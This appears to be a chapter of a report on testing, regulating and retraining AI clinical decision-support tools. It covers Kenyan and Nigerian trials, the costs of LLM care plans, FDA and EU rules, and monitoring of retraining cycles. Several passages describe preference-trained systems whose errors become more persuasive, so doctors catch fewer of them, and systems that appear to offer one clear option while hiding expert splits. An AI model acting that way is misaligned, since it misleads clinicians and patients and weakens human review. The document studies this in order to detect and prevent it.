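OpenAI's result is more credible because the test was probably harder for models than for people, and because the test and its data are open to anyone. About a third of the examples came from physicians trying to find the models' weaknesses, and the company made the hardest conversations 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been. But the same GPT-5.4 scored only 48.1 outside the clinical workspace, so most of the 15-point lead over physicians came from something other than the model's training.

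### Silent running beside normal care

In a silent run, the system receives current patients' records and produces recommendations that nobody treating those patients can see, so bad advice can't mislead their doctors. The records now have gaps, typing errors and test results that arrive late. The team can count how often the system would have raised an alarm and compare its advice with later test results. The team must decide beforehand whether someone will check warnings of immediate danger, because the system may correctly warn that a patient is about to die.

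In a silent run, the patient gets the doctor's treatment even when the system recommends a different one, so nobody learns what the system's treatment would have done. The AI Clinician had the same problem. A silent run also can't show how people will react to the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, learned about clinicians' reactions from live testing. Penda's first idea was to have a model comment when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. In another early version, dismissing a warning could start a new check before the clinician had finished typing, which led to a string of inappropriate pop-ups. A silent run might have revealed excessive warnings, but not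 that clinicians found it awkward to change what they had told patients.

### AI Consult in 2025: fewer errors in the records

Penda ended up with a tool called AI Consult. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the record as the clinician fills it in and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Reading a yellow alert is optional, but the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients without a physician.

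Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records for errors.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

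Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect substantial. When GPT-4.1 rated the records in place of the physicians, the reductions in errors were even larger, at 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

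The reviewers relied on clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more down. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but never recorded the answer would seem to make fewer errors once prompted to record it. The biggest drop in errors was in history-taking, where this is most likely to happen. Several authors also worked for OpenAI or Penda, so a more independent test was needed.

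### The randomised trial of 2026

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without an almost identical version of AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learns something from the tool still knows it when treating the next patient.

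The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians, also unaware of the group, then judged each reported event. The result therefore still depended partly on expert opinion, but these experts judged what had happened to the patient, whereas the 2025 reviewers judged how a plan read.

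An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great with the tool for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. The reviewers didn't know who had used AI, according to University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

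The prescriptions that the researchers counted barely changed either, even though experts rated treatment plans as clearly better. Among patients with a fever of 38°C or more, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Among patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 17% started treatment with the tool and 24% without it. These groups are small, and chance could explain both differences. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

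The 2025 figures help to explain how errors could fall without patients noticing. Avoiding one treatment error in 13.9 visits is a drop of 7.2 percentage points. If that is 13% of the original rate, reviewers found treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the tool. Only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of the errors reviewers find therefore cause no harm that shows up within two weeks, often because the illness clears up by itself. Some may cause harm that a 14-day trial would miss, since untreated high blood pressure, for example, can take years to cause a stroke.

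GPT-4o is also several generations behind current models, so the trial is better evidence about the gap between ratings and outcomes than about what the best systems can now do.

### Why the crude and adjusted results point different ways

The crude failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted result leans in the tool's favor. This is likely because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. The Pipeline clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while the Zimmerman clinic contributed 401 without it and 1,088 with it.

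The table uses those patient numbers with invented failure rates. At both clinics, the tool cuts failures by a fifth.

| Clinic | Patients without the tool | Failure rate | Patients with the tool | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 4.0% | 1,088 | 3.2% |
| Pipeline | 585 | 1.0% | 90 | 0.8% |
| Both together | 986 | 2.2% | 1,178 | 3.0% |

Pooling the clinics makes the tool seem to raise failures from 2.2% to 3.0%, but only because most of its patients came from the clinic where failures were common. Adjusting for the clinic removes this apparent increase. Adjusting for the officer also keeps one very busy officer with unusual results from dominating a group's results.

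The adjusted figure deserves more weight than the crude one, but it rests on limited data. There were 196 failures among 103 officers, or about two each, which is little data for estimating how officers and clinics differ. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. These estimates aren't independent, because the statistical model pulls each one towards the average for all the clinics.

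The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda has over 1,000 visits a day, so this would prevent about five failures a day. A modest benefit is quite possible, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

### How many patients a modest benefit requires

The researchers had planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Suppose the true effect is a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, which is an odds ratio of 0.80, close to their estimate. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each group needs

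$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.020\times 0.980 + 0.016\times 0.984\,]}{(0.020-0.016)^2} \approx 17{,}300 \text{ patients.}$$

This assumes that every patient provides independent information. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so the number has to be multiplied by the design effect,

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per officer and $\rho$ is the correlation between two patients of the same officer. The Kenyan team assumed a $D$ of 1.5 with about 90 patients each, which implies a $\rho$ of only 0.0056. Even so, each group now needs about 26,000 patients, and the whole trial over five times as many as the real one analysed.

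Running the same trial for longer wouldn't have been enough. As each officer sees more patients, $D$ rises too, and a group of 52 officers can never provide more information than $52/0.0056$, or about 9,300, independent patients. A trial of this kind has to recruit more officers. (With 90 patients each, it would need nearly 300 in each group.)

Deaths and hospital admissions matter more and are rarer still. In the group with the tool, 14 patients died or were admitted, compared with 17 in the other group (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.30 to 1.94). The trial therefore can't rule out that the tool nearly doubles the odds of these outcomes, or that it cuts them by two-thirds. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe, but they warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect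 on these events.

A trial meant to show that a system is no more dangerous should set a non-inferiority margin before it starts. This margin is the largest increase in harm that the trial's designers would accept, and the system passes only if the whole interval lies below it. AI Consult would have passed on treatment failures with a margin of two extra failures per 1,000 patients, since the upper end of the interval was one. But the team set no margin in advance, and passing one chosen after the result is known proves little.

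### Three verdicts on the same care in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, that compared different ways of judging an AI system's help. A community health worker examined each of 660 patients, wrote a plan, and revised it after receiving a language model's comments. Neither plan affected the patient. An on-site physician then examined the same patient from scratch, treated them, and later rated both plans without being told which was which.

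The health workers liked the comments. They changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, and said after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, yet 56% of the workers agreed at the end that it had made errors. They had to write an explanation for each error they reported, which may be why they reported so few.

Academic physicians reviewed the notes of 59 patients and strongly preferred the revised plans. The on-site physicians, who had met those patients, saw much less improvement.

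| Who judged the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before the model's comments | Change afterwards (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 59 | 63% | −15.8 |
| On-site physicians, same patients | 59 | 93% | −3.6 |
| On-site physicians, all patients they rated | 450 | 64% | −0.9 |

Only the first change is clearly more than chance. The researchers chose these 59 patients partly because the on-site physician considered the original plan very harmful. That should have made the revised plans look better to the on-site physicians, so the small size of the change in the second row is more notable.

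Much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academics thought this was valuable. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, while the on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on either group's judgment. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the model's comments, health workers dropped 31 malaria tests, one of which was positive. They added 15 tests for urinary infection, with one positive, and 27 for anaemia, also with one positive. Testing everyone with symptoms found anaemia in 11%, so the model seems to have been no better than chance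 at choosing whom to test for it, though 27 tests are too few to be sure. The share of cases in which treatment didn't match the test result stayed at about 7%.

The missed case of malaria came from a misunderstanding. The model had advised confirming that the test was positive before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

Laboratory results also showed gaps in the on-site care. The physicians failed to order a test for about nine in ten patients with anaemia and four in five with urinary infections. Physicians who see the patient have an advantage, but their opinions still can't substitute for data on outcomes.

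### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

A system's effect on patients depends on which of its recommendations doctors follow. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 800 decisions out of 1,000, the system is right in 900, and the two make mistakes independently. The system then gives good advice in 180 cases that the doctor would have got wrong, and bad advice in 80 that the doctor would have got right. If doctors follow 40% of the advice that conflicts with their own view, the advice corrects 72 decisions and spoils 32, a net gain of 40. If training makes the system's errors more persuasive, as in the RLHF experiments described earlier, doctors might follow 70% of the bad advice but still only 40% of the good. The advice would then spoil 56 decisions, and the net gain would fall to 16.

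The Nigerian study gives a rough measure of both rates. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the model's suggestions by whether they would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's or further from it. The table gives the share of each kind that health workers followed, calculated from the study's averages.

| Suggested change | Followed when it moved closer to the physician's plan | Followed when it moved further away |
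|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All, including changes to the history | 37% | 34% |

The health workers had some ability to spot bad prescriptions but almost none to spot bad tests. They knew their plans wouldn't affect anyone, which may have made them less careful, and a physician's plan is an imperfect standard. But they had been told to treat the model's comments as potentially wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with, so telling users to be sceptical isn't enough.

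In Kenya, by contrast, officers often failed to act fully on sound advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from red warnings and considered 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel considered 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Because so little of the advice was unsafe, most of those unjustified decisions must have been failures to act fully on sound advice. These failures may have hidden part of the tool's benefit in the trial.

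The cleanest way to measure over-reliance is to plant errors in the advice, which neither study did. Researchers can give physicians written cases with known answers, randomly make some of the advice wrong, and include a group that gets no advice. The cases have to be simulated because no one should knowingly give false advice to a doctor treating a real patient. The physicians should include both specialists and trainees, who may differ in how much they trust the system. Some of the wrong advice should come from the system's own mistakes, because invented errors are often easier to notice than ones that training has made persuasive.

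### Advice that adds tests

Experts judging a recommendation can easily miss the harm of over-testing, because an extra test looks thorough on the page. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues had 24 AI systems write plans for 200 real visits to American clinics and emergency departments. The researchers priced every test and referral at Medicare rates. The AI plans cost an average of $314 a visit, 3.2 times the $97 average for the treating physicians' plans.

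Tests accounted for $176 of the AI figure and $71 of the physicians', according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). Specialist referrals made up most of the rest. Physicians ordered no tests in 66.5% of visits. Each AI system added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, often a standard blood panel. Systems built for medicine were no more restrained than general ones. Telling the systems to consider cost narrowed the gap but did not close it.

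A needless blood test can harm a patient by leading to unnecessary follow-up. A comprehensive metabolic panel, one of the tests the systems tended to add, includes 14 measurements. If the normal range for each covers 95% of healthy people and the results are independent, a healthy person has a $1 - 0.95^{14} = 51\%$ chance of at least one abnormal result. Real results are correlated, so the chance is lower, but many healthy people would still face worry and further tests, and a few would undergo a risky procedure.

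Some of the extra care was justified. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans included something that guidelines support and the physician had left out. But the physicians had met the patients and may have had unrecorded reasons for not testing. The study priced the plans but didn't track patient outcomes, so it can't show how much of the extra $217 was waste.

The study also doesn't compare models before and after preference training, so the habit could have come from medical texts or from the way the researchers asked for a plan. Preference training could plausibly have contributed, since raters tend to reward completeness and don't pay for the tests. A firm spending limit may help. Medical Economics reports that, on 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system with an $8,000 budget made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost per case, though the physicians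 worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

### The same model with and without preference training

Expert ratings were a poor measure of improvement in the Kenyan and Nigerian studies. In both countries, experts reading the records saw an improvement that outcomes, laboratory tests or physicians who had met the patients couldn't confirm. This is a reason to doubt that training on such ratings would help patients much, but neither study tested that training. AI Consult used a general model with written instructions and no medical fine-tuning by Penda, and the comparison group had no model.

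A direct experiment would take one model after supervised fine-tuning and make two versions of it. One would go through preference training. The other would be fine-tuned further on the answers experts preferred, so that both learn from those answers but only the first learns from the comparisons. Everything else should be identical, including the instructions, screen, answer length limit and warning threshold. A third group would receive usual care, as in the financial trial outlined earlier.

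Neither the two Kenyan studies nor the Nigerian one ran this experiment. The infertility study's blinded review came closer. It compared versions of one model trained with and without GRPO on past cases, but it counted physicians' choices rather than births or complications.

The experiment would be very large if it enrolled everyone. Suppose the two versions give importantly different advice to one patient in five, and preference training cuts treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6% among those patients. Across all patients, the rate then falls only from 2.0% to 1.92%, and each group needs about 471,000 people. Researchers would need far fewer participants if they ran both versions for every patient and randomised only those whose advice differs importantly. Each group would then need 17,300 patients, and screening about 173,000 people would find enough for both groups.

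Researchers can randomise individual patients here, unlike in Kenya, because every doctor sees advice in the same format and needn't know which version produced it. This avoids most of the increase in sample size that clustering would require. But if preference training works partly by making doctors trust the system more, trust gained from using one version will carry over to the other. To measure that effect, researchers would have to keep each doctor on a single version, which would require a larger trial.

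## Approving, monitoring and updating a preference-trained system

No regulator in the United States, Britain or the EU requires the experiment just described before a preference-trained system goes on sale. Many systems need no approval. For the others, the rules require evidence about patients or clients, agreement with experts, or only an orderly process, depending on the product and the country.

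### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software. Congress took part of decision-support software out of this review in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on which products qualify. Software escapes device review if it meets all four criteria that FDA (2026) explains:

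1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

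FDA gives the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, much like the system advising on the woman with pneumonia. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, so it could make that recommendation without any review. A sepsis alarm would need review because it counts as a device, since the doctor has too little time to check it.

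A preference-trained system can appear to meet the "only one option" condition when it does not. Suppose the experts split 70 to 30 between two antibiotics, and training with a weak drift penalty produced a system that names the same drug almost every time. To a user, this would look like a case with one appropriate option. The developer's record of the votes would show the split, but FDA would not normally see that record if the software never came up for review.

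For exempt software, FDA recommends but doesn't require telling doctors how the system arrives at its advice, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the January 2026 changes let more products reach the market without review.

For most AI devices that the FDA reviews, the manufacturer gets clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Manufacturers often submit evidence that the device agrees with expert readers, and seldom a trial that measures patients' health.

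A device developer can also ask FDA to approve a plan for later changes along with the device. This "predetermined change control plan" lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks. The developer can then make those changes without a new application. This suits a system that needs regular retraining, but its value depends on the tests. If the pass mark is agreement with the physicians who use the system, later versions may pass more easily without being any better, as explained below.

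### Medical software in the EU

The EU's device law covers more software. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that almost no medical software currently falls into the lowest risk class, so nearly all of it needs an assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to inspect products. Software isn't exempt just because a doctor can check its advice. The law doesn't cover general reference works, and hospitals that build software for their own patients can avoid most of the requirements under certain conditions.

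Developers must present clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks, and must keep collecting evidence after release. EU guidance lets software developers rely partly on accuracy measured on existing data, rather than only on patient outcomes, and experts may have supplied the reference answers in that data.

The EU's AI Act will add duties on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because the technical standards that developers need were late.

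The duties for medical devices may be reduced before they take effect. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a December 2025 proposal that would exempt devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission specifically applied them. The proposal would also put some software in lower risk classes, and devices in the lowest class wouldn't need a notified body, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote in December, so the changes were still a proposal at the start of that month.

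### Banks and lenders

In April 2026 three American bank regulators replaced guidance that had been in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks validate and monitor their models and have independent experts challenge them. For models that rely heavily on expert judgement, it also recommends outcomes analysis, which "helps to evaluate the quality of that judgment" and is the most important of these checks for preference training.

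A footnote in the revised interagency guidance on model risk management excludes generative AI. The guidance covers a conventional scoring model fitted to loan officers' decisions but not a language model that advises the same officers, although the regulators still expect banks to have suitable controls for the language model. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. The regulators plan to ask for information on generative AI, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026).

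The outcomes in question are also mostly the bank's, and a loan that is good for the bank can still harm the borrower.

American law protects applicants more directly through the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whatever software the lender uses. Lenders may not discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and an applicant who is refused is entitled to the specific main reasons. Preference training could undermine the right to reasons, because a model that has learned to write reasons people like may give a plausible one that had nothing to do with the refusal. A developer can test for this by changing the fact behind the stated reason, for example by lowering the applicant's debt, and checking whether the decision changes. The protection against unintended discrimination is less secure, because in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop treating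 unequal results alone as a violation of its rules. This makes the lender's own fair-lending tests more important.

The EU AI Act lists AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, so the duties for these systems begin in December 2027. Systems that assess only companies aren't on the list. The Act requires good data, documentation and oversight, but not evidence that borrowers end up better off.

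### Investment advice

Rules on investment advice apply to the firm, whether a person or a program produces the recommendation.

| | Main duty | What falls outside | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Advisers owe a fiduciary duty; brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending | General education; for the brokers' rule, institutional customers | A reasonable basis at the time of the advice, and proper handling of conflicts |
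| United Kingdom | Personal recommendations must suit the client | General guidance; lighter rules cover "targeted support" for groups of similar customers | A suitability assessment, plus monitoring of whether retail customers get good outcomes |
| EU | Personal recommendations must suit the client | General information | A suitability assessment, with a written report for retail clients |

Britain comes closest to judging advice by its outcomes, though its regulator also counts non-financial outcomes such as fair value and clear communication. The other two mostly require a defensible process, so an adviser who sincerely believes in expensive funds can document the client's needs, disclose the fees and still recommend one.

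In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest built into their predictive technology. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The EU AI Act does not include investment advice on its high-risk list.

### When a person's review changes the legal status

Under FDA's fourth criterion, a doctor's ability to review the software's advice is a reason for the agency not to review the software. This seems reasonable for a drug-interaction warning, because the doctor can look up the two drugs, but it is much less convincing for a system that has learned to win the doctor's approval.

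The criterion covers what the developer intends and discloses, but it doesn't set a rate at which doctors must catch bad advice. In the RLHF experiment described earlier, readers could check every claim against the passage, yet their review stopped 53 of every 100 errors before training and only 30 after it. Doctors could likewise catch a smaller share of a medical system's errors after training, even as its sources and reasons became easier to read, which would make it look better under the criterion.

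The FDA describes automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and treats urgent decisions differently because of it. But doctors who aren't rushed can also accept a wrong recommendation if it is argued well.

FDA adds that some developers may need usability tests to check whether they meet the criterion. Those tests should include wrong advice. If the true rates at which people accept wrong recommendations were 47% for one version and 70% for the other, about 70 independent judgements of wrong recommendations from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a system's errors became this much harder to catch, it should lose the exemption, because the exemption depends on people catching errors.

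European data-protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score already counts as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even when someone at the lender formally decides. On this approach, a more persuasive system is more likely to fall under the strict rules, which seems appropriate.

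### The record a developer should keep

When its high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will require documentation of where training data came from and how people labelled it. None of the rules above specifically requires developers to record what the judges were paid or how they settled disagreements. Developers should record both anyway, because a fault in the preferences may only emerge years later.

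| Record | Why someone may need it |
|---|---|
| Each judge's profession, specialty, country and experience, under a code instead of a name | To see whose standards the system learned |
| Pay per hour or per case, time spent, and any commission or payment from a manufacturer | To find rushed or conflicted judgements |
| Which decision-support software the judge used at work, and when | To find judgements that another system may have influenced |
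| What the judge saw, including any machine-written draft | To repeat the judgement under the same conditions |
| Every individual vote, agreement for each type of decision, and each judge's consistency on repeated cases | To tell a real split from carelessness |
| How conflicts were settled, who had the last word, and the minority's reasons | To reopen the question when new evidence appears |
| Model version, drift penalty and test results before and after training, including results that got worse | To trace a bad recommendation to the change that caused it |

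The row on software would have helped after the Practice Fusion case. A conflict-of-interest form would have shown nothing, but the doctors knew which software they used. With that information, a developer could have removed those doctors' judgements on painkillers in 2020 and checked whether the system's advice changed.

### How agreement rises without accuracy

Once a system is in use, doctors' decisions partly reflect its advice. If the developer treats those decisions as fresh expert preferences, the system is learning from its own output.

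In a hypothetical example of 1,000 decisions with two options each, doctors working alone get 800 right. Version 1 of the system also gets 800 right, and its mistakes are independent of the doctors'. They agree on 680 decisions (640 where both are right and 40 where both are wrong). In the other 320, each is right half the time.

Now suppose doctors who see the advice switch to it in half the cases where they are wrong and the system is right, and in half the cases where the reverse is true. They correct 80 of their mistakes and make 80 new ones. The number of correct decisions stays at 800, but recorded decisions now match the system's advice in 840 cases. The developer trains version 2 on these records, and the process repeats with the same kinds of cases.

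| Version | Agreement with doctors' own view | Agreement with recorded decisions | Correct decisions | Doctors' mistakes it could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 84% | 80% | 160 |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 80% | 80 |
| 3 | 92% | 96% | 80% | 40 |

As the system's agreement with its users rises from 84% to 92% and then 96%, it is turning into a copy of them and losing its main value, which was that its recommendations were sometimes better than their own judgment. On a dashboard, those figures would look like steady improvement.

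The table assumes that each version reproduces the recorded decisions exactly, that doctors' own views never change, and that doctors can't tell good advice from bad. If they instead followed 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, 832 decisions would be right. If they followed 40% of the good and 60% of the bad, 768 would be. Agreement with recorded decisions would be 84% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether patients are gaining or losing.

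Doctors' own views will probably change too. They may learn from good advice, or pick up a habit from bad advice, as the Practice Fusion users seem to have done. Agreement would then rise even among doctors who decide before seeing the system's recommendation.

The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased output influences later input. It leaves the method to developers and to the standards.

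### One retraining cycle

Suppose a group of hospitals starts using version 1 of an antibiotic system in January and plans to release version 2 in July.

From the start, the software picks one non-urgent case in twenty at random and asks the doctor to enter a decision before it shows the advice. The doctor then sees the advice and can change the decision, so the patient loses nothing. About 930 of these cases are enough to estimate a 68% agreement rate to within 3 percentage points. If agreement is 68% in these cases and 84% in the rest, the gap measures the system's influence on doctors and is not evidence that its advice is good. Some of the same cases should go to doctors at hospitals that don't use the system, since the local doctors may have started making decisions the way it does.

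In April the developer assembles the new preference data, which can include judgements that doctors made before seeing the advice. Decisions made after seeing it are better used to find cases for fresh judges to review, because a doctor may accept advice only out of deference and can override it for several reasons. The developer adds all of this to the record described above.

In June version 2 is run on the frozen tests, which are cases that nobody has used for training. Their answers come from laboratory results, later diagnoses or good trials wherever possible. The developer should keep some cases sealed for the final decision, because a test that guides every adjustment gradually becomes part of the training. Frozen tests also go out of date. Bacteria become resistant, so a drug that was right in the 2024 cases may fail in 2026. The developer therefore needs a new set of recent cases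 alongside the old one.

Each update should be compared with the version that was originally approved as well as with its immediate predecessor. Suppose the rule lets each update raise the share of emergencies missed by up to 1 percentage point. Ten updates could all pass and together raise that share by 10 points over the version the hospitals agreed to use.

How much review an update needs should depend on what it changes:

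- A correction to a drug name, or a new table of local resistance, can go out after automatic tests.
- New preference data, a new reward model or a weaker drift penalty can alter any recommendation, so someone outside the training team should approve it.
- A new kind of patient or decision needs the same evidence as a new product.

A supplier's change to the underlying language model belongs in the middle group, even if the hospital's developer changed nothing. The contract should therefore let the developer stay on a fixed version until testing is complete.

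In July the hospitals begin introducing version 2 to wards in random order, starting with a few while the others keep using version 1. This makes differences in outcomes easier to interpret than if the hospitals compared this year's patients with last year's. The hospitals track treatment failures, kidney damage and deaths, with separate figures for groups chosen in advance, including older patients and patients with weak kidneys.

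Harm is slow to detect in small groups of patients. Suppose 4 patients with weak kidneys normally suffer further kidney damage each month, and the hospitals investigate if there are 10 or more. False alarms would occur in about 0.8% of months. But if version 2 doubles the true rate to 8, there is only a 28% chance of triggering an investigation in a given month. Counting over three months and investigating at 21 or more raises the chance of detection to about 76%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, but about 12 additional patients will have been hurt by then.

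Withdrawal therefore can't depend on outcome counts alone. A single recommendation of a lethal dose that gets past the automatic checks should suspend dosing advice, whether or not the doctor caught it. For less severe faults, hospitals should set the thresholds before release, because people who have spent six months on an update will find reasons to keep it. The hospitals also need a named person who can switch the system off without asking the developer, and a tested way to go back to version 1. Often it will be enough to withdraw one type of advice and leave the rest running.

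### Do heavy requirements delay useful tools?

Delaying approval could harm many patients. The Kenyan trial's best estimate is that AI Consult would prevent about 1,800 treatment failures a year at 1,000 visits a day. If that estimate is right, a regulator who withheld the tool for a year to wait for a bigger trial would let those failures happen. Such failures get little attention because nobody can identify the patients whom an unavailable tool would have helped.

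Manufacturers also object to duplicated rules. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry association MedTech Europe, argues that medical AI should follow a single path through the device laws, without separate AI Act requirements. The complaint is fair where two laws require the same evidence in different forms. The Digital Omnibus partly addresses it by letting the Commission limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection.

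By contrast, Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Harvard-affiliated centre, argued at a 2025 symposium covered by Penn LDI that insisting on a clinician in every decision can waste a good system, since giving people an AI system doesn't inherently improve their performance. Rodman would let AI do the tasks it does well while people supervise less closely, and considers liability the biggest obstacle because it currently falls on the individual clinician. The talk cited a study in which 77% of an AI system's recommendations were rated optimal, compared with 67% of physicians' decisions. The study again measured ratings rather than outcomes, so it is weak support for taking the doctor out of routine decisions, especially where a system has been trained on such ratings.

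The first reply to this is that the Kenyan figure is uncertain and could plausibly be anything from roughly 4,700 failures prevented in a year to 365 caused. Germany's association of testing bodies, the TÜV-Verband, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against taking medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members earn money from testing, and MedTech Europe's members save money when there is less of it, so neither group's position is strong evidence.

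Most of the safeguards in the retraining cycle don't delay a release. Judging 930 cases at seven minutes each takes about 109 hours, which costs around $11,000 at $100 an hour, and doctors do this work while the system is running. Keeping records of the votes and pay rates costs almost nothing if the developer plans for it. A trial with tens of thousands of patients takes years, but a regulator can get much of the same information by allowing an early release on condition that hospitals adopt the system in random order and report what happens. Early release would be too risky for a system that gives urgent advice or sets potentially dangerous doses, which should show a benefit in a smaller controlled trial first. For a tool that reminds clinicians to check a patient's blood pressure, waiting for such a trial would probably do more harm than good.
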